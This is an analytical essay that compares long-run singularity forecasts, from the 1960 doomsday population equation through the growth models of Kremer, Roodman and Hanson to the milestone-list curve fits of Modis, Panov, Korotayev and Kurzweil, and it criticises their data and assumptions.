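The world had about 8.3 billion people when the predicted date arrived, as DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The forecast is too high even allowing for the 1960 paper's error of plus or minus 5.5 years in the singularity date. Moving the date to the end of that range, in 2032, and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

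People have disagreed about how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the date. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) took it literally, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described the equations as earnest and scholarly. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated date of 2026.87 is rounded to two decimal places, so it covers about four days in mid-November and left room to choose the 13th.

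In 2026 Javier Birchenall reflected on the "doomsday" paper in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, published in the journal Science. Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall had overlooked that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster had told Rocha that he wanted to show that a model with fixed behaviour was hopeless, and to persuade people to limit population growth themselves.

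The paper supports Rocha on this point. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold births at the level of deaths. But both the curve fit and the data were serious, and the authors argued with some confidence that technology would keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. It is therefore fair to test the equation, even though they didn't expect infinitely many people. The control they wanted came mostly from families choosing to have fewer children, which the equation cannot represent.

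### More people and more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a firmer economic basis in 1993. Everyone can use the same idea for a better plough, whereas a field can feed only one family at a time. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes discoveries twice as fast.

A simple version of his model has three steps. Output depends on technology, A, and population, N:

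Y = A·N^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Next, suppose that population always grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, m. Setting Y/N = m gives

N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is one half, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 2 percent more people. Finally, let the growth rate of technology be proportional to population, g·N. Then

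(1/N)·dN/dt = g·N/(1−α)

This is the simple hyperbola again. More people produce more ideas, which support more people, who produce ideas faster still.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer, using data up to 1960, estimated the growth rate to be proportional to population raised to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This comparison supports the idea that larger populations innovate more, and it doesn't depend on fitting a curve. But it covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and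 animals.

The loop continues only if extra output leads to extra people, and this stopped happening during the twentieth century. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow, until families are small despite being richer than before. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as the point when the approach to a singularity was cancelled.

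Limits on human reproduction would eventually have slowed the loop even without this change. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. On the hyperbola, population doubles in ten years once the singularity date is twenty years away, so actual growth had to fall behind the curve by about then.

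### Adding chance to the hyperbola

Output can keep growing when families get smaller, so Roodman fitted his model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, with both figures in 1990 dollars. In simplified form, his model is

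growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is output, s is a constant and δ allows for depreciation, such as buildings wearing out and skills being lost. B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. At B = 0, growth is exponential, and any positive B can produce a singularity date.

Earlier authors drew a smooth curve and treated each deviation as an isolated error. In Roodman's model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth. He simulated many alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. In one, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

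Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from 2019, the median singularity date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. If the equation is right and stays right, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Different choices of data moved the median date between 2041 and 2060. Roodman also raised every figure by an amount that reflected its uncertainty, which was largest for the oldest figures, and then lowered them all in the same way. These changes moved the median only to 2043 and 2050. Errors in ancient data therefore have little effect on the date if they all go in the same direction. The test is less informative about errors that vary from one estimate to the next, which could create or hide a period of faster growth.

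The model fits recent centuries poorly. Roodman ran a hindcast for each observation from 1600 onwards. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. The four latest observations, all since 1990, were at low percentiles. If the model were right, observations would be spread evenly over the percentiles, without runs of high or low values. In Open Philanthropy's essay, Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

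We can roughly estimate the recent error by ignoring δ and the shocks. An economy that will reach infinity in T years then grows at a rate of 1/(B·T). With B = 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, this is 6.5 percent a year, rising to 8.7 percent by 2026. The world economy has actually grown by about 3 percent a year. If we restart the calculation from the size of the economy in 2026, the singularity date moves from 2047 to about 2051.

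### Why the growth models explode

Roodman argues that explosive growth follows naturally from standard economics. In Robert Solow's models from the 1950s, an economy settles into steady growth because technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman also lets output affect technology and labour.

His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Suppose one generation invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36. In the third generation, each input would rise from 6 to 42 and output would grow 49-fold. Growth can accelerate like this even if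 new ideas become harder to find, as long as resources for finding them grow fast enough.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. New technology takes time to spread, and a model that moves in finite steps gives enormous numbers but never infinity. When he added natural resources that production uses up to the model, the simulated economy shot upward and then collapsed. He concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output could soar, plunge or do both. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

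The conclusion about instability is more defensible than the date because it doesn't depend on the exact value of B. It still requires output to keep feeding back into every input, and the demographic transition shows that one of these connections can weaken within a couple of generations after holding for thousands of years.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, each much faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits this idea to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In his interpretation, a new way of producing things can grow inside an older economy for a long time without affecting total growth much, but it grows faster than the rest and eventually dominates the total.

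His preferred model has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Growth in output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 590-fold so far |

The last column converts Hanson's figures, which he gives as numbers of doublings. The modes can overlap, and a separate constant sets how gradual each transition is. In his estimates, farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. The transition from farming to industry was much slower because they helped each other, so he could date the dominance of industry to 2020, more than two centuries after the first factories.

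To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that future transitions would resemble past ones in how much growth speeds up and how much the economy grows before the new mode arrives. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of about one or two weeks.

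Dating the transition was harder. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have begun in 1996 or 1976, both already past when he wrote. When he counted only the growth of each mode's own contribution while it was dominant, he got 2067 and 2075. The forecast of a twenty-first-century transition therefore depends heavily on how the doublings are counted.

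The estimate of the next doubling time also changed between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list, puts it between one month and four years. The May 2000 version gives "weeks, not years". In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of "days, not years".

The economic record is weak evidence because it contains three modes and only two transitions. If another transition occurs and the logarithms of the speed-up factors follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent prediction interval calculated from the first two factors puts the next doubling time anywhere from about seven years to about an hour and a half. That range includes the possibility of no speed-up.

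Hanson added a comparison from biology, where the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Growth in the hunting era was roughly 150 times as fast. Including this third factor narrows the range to between about three days and seven weeks. Almost all the apparent precision therefore comes from treating brain growth as an earlier stage of economic growth, though Hanson himself says the two are not directly comparable.

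Even if the speed-up were known more precisely, there would be little reason to expect the pattern to continue. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the extrapolation a reasonable best guess if growth modes follow a regular pattern, but finds no strong reason to think they do.

### One curve or several modes

Hanson compared the two readings. His three-mode model had an average error of 1.7 percent, and a version that simply added four exponentials had an error of 1.8 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola became infinite in 2004 and had an error of 10 percent.

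This comparison favours the growth modes, but less than the percentages suggest. Each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three. The remaining errors in his fit also came in waves of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so the 54 points are far from independent. A smooth hyperbola is also a weaker alternative to the growth modes than Roodman's version, which predicts that history will drift away from the curve.

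Hanson also tried a hindcast. Using only data up to 1900, the model with four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase in output over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. His preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase because it placed the transition to industry about forty years too late. Hanson knew what had happened in the twentieth century when he chose both formulas, so this was not a full test of either.

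Some of the best evidence for a separate industrial mode comes from Roodman's test of his own rival model, which gave high percentiles for 1820, 1870 and 1913. The period since 1990 counts against both readings. Hanson's preferred model predicts that growth in 2020 would be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, with a doubling time of about 12.5 years. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* describes an economy that doubles every 15 years and is slowly approaching a doubling time of six. By Open Philanthropy's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

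The two readings also differ less about the distant future than they seem to. If each new mode were over a hundred times as fast as the last and ended after a similar amount of growth, the modes would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Hanson thinks physical limits would stop the sequence long before that.

Other close fits depend on the period chosen. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) assumes that output per person above subsistence is proportional to population, which makes total surplus output proportional to population squared. The fit between output and population has an R² of 0.998, but the data run from 1 CE to 1973, stopping just after population growth peaked. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* also found faster-than-exponential population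 growth up to 1970.

*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) uses a more flexible equation, in which the growth rate varies as exp(K·N), where N is population. As population rises, growth accelerates if K is positive and slows if K is negative. Changing K from one period to the next allows the equation to describe accelerations, plateaus and the slowdown after about 1970. The equation doesn't predict when K will change next, so the forecasts vary. A return to the earlier accelerating regime could bring a singularity as early as 2053. If a crisis reduced the number of people the Earth could support to 2 billion, the population would halve by 2064.

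### How much the early figures can support

Ben Garfinkel thinks the older figures are too poor to support a hyperbola. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer and Roodman both used an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

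Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is not very reassuring because, as Roodman notes, authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. He uses uncertainties of 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, taken from a database built for climate modelling. The doomsday equation, which came within 7 percent of its data in 1960, gives about 95 million people for 1 CE, far below the McEvedy and Jones estimate of 170 million that most later authors used.

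The population in 1 CE is uncertain, and the estimate used can determine whether growth appears to have accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. The table assumes a population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 610 million in 1700, and gives two possible figures for 1 CE. The second is at the top of the 75 percent range.

| Population in 1 CE | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 CE to 1700 |
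|---|---|---|
| 170 million | about 1,850 years | about 920 years |
| 300 million | about 1,600 years | about 1,660 years |

The growth rate doubled after 1 CE if the lower figure is used, but with the higher figure a single exponential fits the whole period from the beginning of farming to 1700.

Garfinkel also ran a regression on the population estimates up to 1700 and couldn't reject exponential growth. His 95 percent range for the exponent on population was about −0.2 to 0.5, where zero means exponential growth and Kremer's theory predicts about 1. He put little weight on this result because it used the same bad data. Studies that infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains show bursts of growth in different regions at different times. Garfinkel thinks these studies are better grounded than the global estimates and are slight evidence against the hyperbola, but he sees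 about a one in three chance that they can't help distinguish the two readings.

He concludes that growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that this could have been a single transition. Farming societies relied on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, had few educated people and did almost no organised research. He finds it plausible that several of these conditions changed together. The arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas after 1492 may also have caused a surge in population that owed little to a growing stock of ideas.

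Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post that rejecting an exponent of 1 doesn't matter much, because any exponent above zero still leads to a singularity. He also objected that people can't say which curve fits better until they specify how the errors should behave. A wrong curve usually leaves long runs of errors in one direction, which a statistical test can detect. Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and called the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's work, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce such episodes.

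His first point is mathematically correct, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the data. Garfinkel's range includes zero as well as many positive values, so we can't tell from the pre-1700 figures whether there was any feedback.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures from 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, but still thought continuous acceleration was the better default. He reasoned that growth sped up between the earliest periods and the present, and also within the better-documented centuries after 1500, and that a single accelerating process needs fewer constants than three exponentials. He also thought three exponentials fit the data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would be messy and need not look like the sum of two exponentials.

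Christiano is right that bad data don't favour growth modes over a hyperbola. Without reliable data for the middle of the record, both readings rest on little more than the large differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies, so neither supports a date for the next acceleration. Christiano summed up his view of the historical record as "maybe, maybe not".

### Growth in the richest countries

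The best economic records cover the countries with the most advanced technology and show little acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts the rate in the leading countries at about 2 percent a year since 1900 and finds no sign that growth is speeding up. Much of the faster growth in world output since 1950 came from poorer countries adopting technology that already existed, which they can do only until they catch up.

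Roodman considers this steadiness the real puzzle. Models produce constant growth only when modelers assume something that grows at a constant rate. Population is the natural candidate, but American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. He suggests that the two steady centuries may be a pause in a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown. Either is possible, but a theory that explains the poorly measured millennia and not the well-measured centuries is supported only by the weaker evidence.

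Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that modern productivity growth isn't even exponential. It is additive, which means that productivity, A, rises by a roughly constant amount each year:

A(t) = A₀ + c·t

The percentage growth rate is c/A, so it falls as productivity rises. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year. After 50 years it reaches 200 and grows by only 1 percent a year. Exponential growth of 2 percent a year would have taken it to 269 over the same period.

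All of these results can be written as dy/dt = k·y^r. The exponent r is 0 for additive growth, 1 for exponential growth and above 1 for hyperbolic growth, with 1.55 in Roodman's preferred estimate and 2.01 in the doomsday equation. These values don't directly contradict one another because they describe different quantities. Output can grow faster than productivity when people also add workers, machines and buildings. But growth accelerates in Kremer's and Roodman's models because a larger economy improves its technology at a faster percentage rate. Additive growth means this rate has been falling in the period with the best data.

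## Milestone lists placed on one curve

Population and output have units, even if their early values are rough, but a milestone list contains only dates, so anyone fitting a curve to it has to derive a quantity from them. Ray Kurzweil, the physicist Theodore Modis and the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev each did this with the same list and reached a different conclusion about the future.

The idea goes back at least to 1909, when the American historian Henry Adams wrote *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. Adams supposed that each phase of human thought lasts for the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. A mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900 would lead to an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about 4 years, ending in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the end would come in about 2025. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity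 and its Big History Implications*, gives both dates and thinks this was probably the earliest attempt to calculate a singularity from human history. Adams's rule is flawed because its results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or 5 years.

### How Modis and Panov made their lists

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with some colleagues. Critics said the choice might be biased. In response, Modis (2002) combined thirteen timelines, with 302 entries in total, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The timelines included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and lists from the American Museum of Natural History, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

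The timelines often gave different dates for the same event. Their dates for the first use or control of fire include 1.3 million, 1 million, 410,000 and 230,000 years ago. One timeline dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while several others date it to about 5,000 years ago. Modis sorted all the entries into time intervals that get longer further back, and chose the lengths so that each interval contained one cluster of entries. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical milestone". His list has 28 of these, starting with the Big Bang. The version Kurzweil used has 27 and starts with the Milky Way.

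Clustering produces some odd results. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated to about 55 million years ago instead of 66 million, because it shares a cluster with later events. Agriculture is dated to 11,000 years ago in one version of the list and 19,200 years ago in another, where two neighbouring labels are swapped. The swap doesn't change the fitted curve, which uses only the dates.

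The twentieth century is the weakest part of the list. Of the twelve timelines by other people, only Sagan's covered it, with a single entry for the whole century's science and technology. Modis compiled the thirteenth timeline himself, partly to fill this gap, so the milestones for 1950 and 1995 come from his list alone. Modis acknowledged other weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He had supplied the dates for Boyer's list himself, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

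Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time, without knowing of Modis's work. He published the list in 2005. Korotayev compared Panov's references with Modis's and found no source in common. Of the 30 works Panov used, 18 were by Russian scientists and nine were Russian translations of Western books.

| Modis's milestone | Modis's date | Panov's revolution | Panov's date |
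|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion, land plants, insects, amphibians | 430 million years ago | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago |
| Domestication of fire, *Homo heidelbergensis* | 325,000 years ago | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000–600,000 years ago |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 years ago | Neolithic revolution | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 1775 | Steam and electricity, mechanised industry | 1830–1840 |
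| Modern physics, radio, electricity, car, aeroplane | 1900 | No entry | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, Second World War, Cold War, Sputnik | 1950 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, sequencing of the human genome | 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 |

Bundling several events into one entry makes it hard to say what a milestone is. The entry for 1950 combines two scientific discoveries, an electronic component, a war, a political conflict and a satellite, which together span about two decades. The lists also overlap less than one might expect. The origin of life is the only event to which Modis and Panov give nearly the same name and the same date. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

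### The equal-importance assumption

Modis wanted to forecast complexity, but he knew of no general way to measure it. He started instead from a definition:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

His reasoning was that a milestone matters more if it changes more, and also if the world it creates lasts longer. He then assumed that all the milestones on his list are equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT is the wait until the next milestone, the complexity that a milestone added is

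ΔC = I/ΔT

The values on the vertical axis come entirely from this assumption. Modis's graph shows the reciprocal of the waiting time, and he didn't measure the complexity of anything. The table applies the formula to five of his milestones.

| Milestone | Years until the next milestone | Complexity added (agriculture = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 6,093 | 1 |
| Printing press, scientific method | 314 | 19 |
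| Steam engine | 125 | 49 |
| Modern physics, electricity, car | 50 | 122 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 135 |

By this calculation, the transistor and the developments listed with it added 135 times as much complexity as agriculture did. The only evidence for the figure is that the interval before the next milestone was 135 times shorter than the one after agriculture.

Modis defended the assumption by arguing that he had kept only the most important milestones, so their average importance should be high and the differences between them fairly small. That might be true of importance in the everyday sense, but his formula requires it to be true of the product of complexity and waiting time, and he had no separate measurement of complexity to check this. Modis (2026) still relies on the assumption in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, where he calls it a simplification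 but considers the milestones "broadly comparable in civilizational weight".

Korotayev plots the same reciprocal but interprets it as the growth rate of complexity. He assumes that every milestone adds one level of complexity, so a milestone followed by a 45-year wait represents growth of 1/45 of a level per year. On this assumption, the transistor added as much complexity as agriculture, but at a faster rate. The dates fit both interpretations equally well.

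### Kurzweil's countdown charts

*The Singularity Is Near* has several versions of a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Kurzweil plotted his own list of events on both logarithmic and linear time axes, and made another chart from Modis's canonical milestones. Korotayev thought the origin of Kurzweil's own list was unclear, so he analysed the chart based on Modis's. Kurzweil did publish source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, which cite research papers such as a 1999 study of carbon particles in ancient rocks from Greenland. These papers support the dates of particular events but can't show that the events belong on the list.

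All the charts plot the time until the next event on the vertical axis, so Kurzweil didn't need Modis's assumption about complexity to draw them. But he had to treat the evolution of cells, the appearance of art and the invention of the computer as steps of the same kind. The times between events shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil concluded that biological evolution and technology form one accelerating process, and he expects the acceleration to continue.

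Kurzweil called this acceleration exponential but didn't fit an equation to the charts. He based his 2045 date for the Singularity on his forecasts of computing power. He used the charts as supporting evidence that rapid change is normal over the long run, a weaker use than the title "Countdown" suggests.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev followed Panov in turning each wait into a rate. If the next milestone comes 50 years later, the rate is 1/50, or 0.02 milestones per year. He then looked for the singularity date that let a power law fit these rates best. For Modis's list, the result was almost exactly

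y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. Panov's list gave a very similar curve.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in the numerator | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent on the time remaining | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Singularity date | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

The wait for the next milestone is always a little less than half the time remaining until 2029. Milestones occurred roughly once every billion years two billion years ago, once every thousand years two thousand years ago, and once a century in 1829.

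Korotayev's points curve steeply upward on a semi-log plot, where exponential growth would be a straight line. He was therefore right that the pattern is hyperbolic in calendar time and that Kurzweil was wrong to call it exponential.

Modis also called the trend exponential, because his horizontal axis shows the number of the milestone (first, second, third and so on) instead of the year. If successive waits between milestones are 32, 16, 8 and 4 years, and keep halving, the rate doubles with each milestone, so it grows exponentially with the milestone number. But all the waits together add up to only 64 years, and at each milestone the rate equals 2 divided by the years remaining. Plotted against the year, the rate therefore follows a hyperbola with a constant of 2, very close to Korotayev's 2.054. The waits in Modis's exponential fit shrink by a factor of about 2.1 each time, so the rate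 in his fit also reaches infinity at a finite date, in the early 2020s.

The waits range from 6 billion years to 45 years, so an R² of 0.999 does not mean that the equation closely matches each one. The waits calculated from Modis's dates typically differ from the equation's values by about 20 percent. The wait after the first stone tools was about one and a half times as long as the equation gives.

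The singularity date is also much less certain than the fit suggests, because only the latest milestones affect it. Moving the date by 20 years changes the time remaining at the invention of agriculture by about 0.2 percent, but the time remaining in 1950 by a quarter. A hyperbola drawn through just two of Modis's waits, those that began in 1775 and 1900, gives a singularity date of 1983, while one drawn through the waits that began in 1900 and 1950 gives 2400.

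Panov's own calculation shows the same problem. He assumed each phase of evolution is shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and found that the series ended in 2004. Korotayev got 2027 from the same list with a different method. In 2001, another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had calculated 1981 from his own list.

Korotayev at first had serious doubts about the events and dates Modis and Panov chose. He says he took their work seriously only after he found that the two lists gave nearly the same equation. The agreement is surprising, but it is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because the different books Modis and Panov read describe the same fossils, archaeological periods and recent inventions. The habits of people who compile such lists could also make the two lines similar.

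Both dates are also close to 2026.87, the date from the 1960 population hyperbola. Korotayev admits that the match between the dates is largely coincidence but thinks the curves are really connected. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that during human history the population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the intervals between revolutions shortened by about the same factor. If more people produce more inventions, population growth could explain the hyperbolic acceleration in this period, although the population figures for most of it are very poor. It can't explain why the same equation should fit more than three billion years of evolution before animals existed.

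### Opposite forecasts from the same dates

Modis fitted an exponential curve and the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve to his complexity values. On the bell-shaped curve, each milestone adds more complexity than the last until the midpoint and less afterwards. The equal-importance formula gives a longer wait for the next milestone when less complexity is added. The table compares the dates from his 2012 chapter with those from a literal extension of Korotayev's hyperbola, starting from the internet milestone in 1995.

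| Milestone after the internet | Modis's exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola, extended | Modis's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2012 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 |

All three curves go through roughly the same points up to 1995, but the dates they give for the third milestone after that differ by more than a century. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* makes the same observation about Modis's data, which one can read as the first half of a logistic curve or as a sequence that ends in a singularity.

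Modis preferred the logistic curve, partly because the exponential leads to absurd results. He wrote that it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. The exponential he fitted gave a new milestone every six days by 2022 and an infinite number less than a year later. Two decades after the first paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* found that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. This is good evidence against the exponential, if one accepts Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone. It doesn't establish that the logistic curve is right, because many other curves also never reach infinity.

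Modis's other reason was the quality of the fit. If the logistic curve were correct, there would be about a 70 percent chance of random errors producing a fit at least as poor as his. For the exponential the figure was 30 percent, and neither is low enough to reject the curve. Comparing the two directly favours the logistic more clearly. It has one more constant than the exponential, and it reduced the total squared error, measured in units of the estimated uncertainty, from 28.3 to 20.2. But when a milestone came from only one timeline, Modis had no spread of dates to estimate its uncertainty from, so he arbitrarily used the average. This affects milestones in the twentieth century, where the two curves begin to separate.

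The 2002 case for a slowdown depended mainly on one gap between milestones. After the 50-year gap from 1900 to 1950, the exponential implied a gap of about 24 years, but the next milestone on the list came 45 years later. If Modis had chosen the personal computer of the 1970s as the next milestone instead of the internet, the slowdown would have largely disappeared.

Modis's logistic fits also showed the usual bias towards a midpoint close to the present. His 2002 fit put the midpoint at milestone 27.89 of 28, which he dated to about 1990. When he fitted a list of 13 evolutionary transitions by the writer Richard Coren, the midpoint was at 12.83, or about 1860. Modis regarded the agreement as corroboration, though he admitted that its closeness was fortuitous. He also inferred from the symmetry of the logistic curve that the universe has about 15 billion years left, but a few twentieth-century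 dates can't support that conclusion.

Korotayev argues against extending his own hyperbola literally. He interprets the singularity date as a sign that the old pattern must end and that change will slow afterwards. His main evidence is world population, which stopped following its own hyperbola decades before that date. He thinks the pace of major evolutionary change has also begun to slow.

A slowdown is more plausible than infinite change in 2029, but the idea comes from an analogy with population and from separate studies of economic growth and innovation. The milestone list itself gives no date for a turning point. Population data show the slowdown as a falling growth rate, whereas a slowdown in milestones could only appear as a long, unfinished wait for the next one.

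Korotayev also criticises the historian Akop Nazaretyan for writing that several researchers had independently calculated a singularity around the middle of the twenty-first century. According to Korotayev, Panov's calculation gave 2004, and neither Kurzweil nor the Australian economic historian Graeme Snooks calculated a date from the curve.

### Kurzweil's reply to Modis

Modis also argued more generally against Kurzweil that every exponential in nature turns into an S-curve. He estimated that by the time such growth seriously affects society, it can usually increase only about tenfold more before reaching its ceiling. His examples were American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on Intel's processors, which he expected to rise less than eightfold after 2012.

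In a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves in his book. He said his claim concerned calculations per dollar across successive technologies, not transistor counts, and estimated that physics still allowed a trillions-fold improvement. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, commented that the critical question is how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires.

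Kurzweil was right that a list of other things that levelled off is weak evidence about computing. Modis's limit for chips has also turned out to be much too low in general. His latest example, an Intel processor, has about 3 billion transistors, while each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell, which isn't an Intel processor, has over thirty times as many. But Kurzweil doesn't discuss Modis's milestone forecasts in his reply. If Kurzweil's argument depends only on computing, the charts that begin with the origin of life add very little to it.

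### AI as the latest milestone

Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024 and kept his date of 2045. Modis (2025) made larger changes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He narrowed the study to human history, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences, and two of them suggested additional events. He also used 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. He grouped the new collection's 128 entries into 14 milestones, the last of which is the emergence of AI in 2023.

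This milestone arrived ten years before Modis's logistic forecast of 2033. The wait since the internet was 28 years, compared with 38 in the logistic forecast and about 13 in the exponential one, so the logistic forecast was closer in proportional terms. But the result depends on the date chosen for AI. If Modis had dated it from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by large margins, the wait would have been 17 years, almost exactly what Korotayev's hyperbola gives. In his 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that there was no obvious candidate yet for the next milestone, and argued that people usually recognise milestones at once.

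Modis sees the new data as support for his earlier conclusion that complexity is at its peak. The waits between his milestones since the Industrial Revolution are now 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. No wait on the new list is longer than the one before, and by his formula the internet added more complexity than any earlier milestone. The waits did shorten more slowly than before, when they had been shrinking by a factor of two or three, but all of the predicted decline lies beyond the data. The curve's midpoint has also moved forward with the list and is now at milestone 13.7 of 14.

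The complexity value for AI, at the top of the curve, is a forecast because the formula can't give a milestone's complexity until the next one arrives. Modis expects the next milestone in 2050–2052 and suggests it could be a combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. His curves put the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

Modis's 2026 article adds a theoretical reason to expect complexity to peak. Cream and coffee are simple to describe before they mix and after they have mixed completely, but they form complicated swirls in between. Disorder, or entropy, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis suggests that human society follows the same course, and he notes that the yearly increase in world population peaked about 25 years before his complexity curve. He grants that this doesn't prove a causal connection. The coffee example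 makes an eventual decline plausible, but it can't show how far along this course society is.

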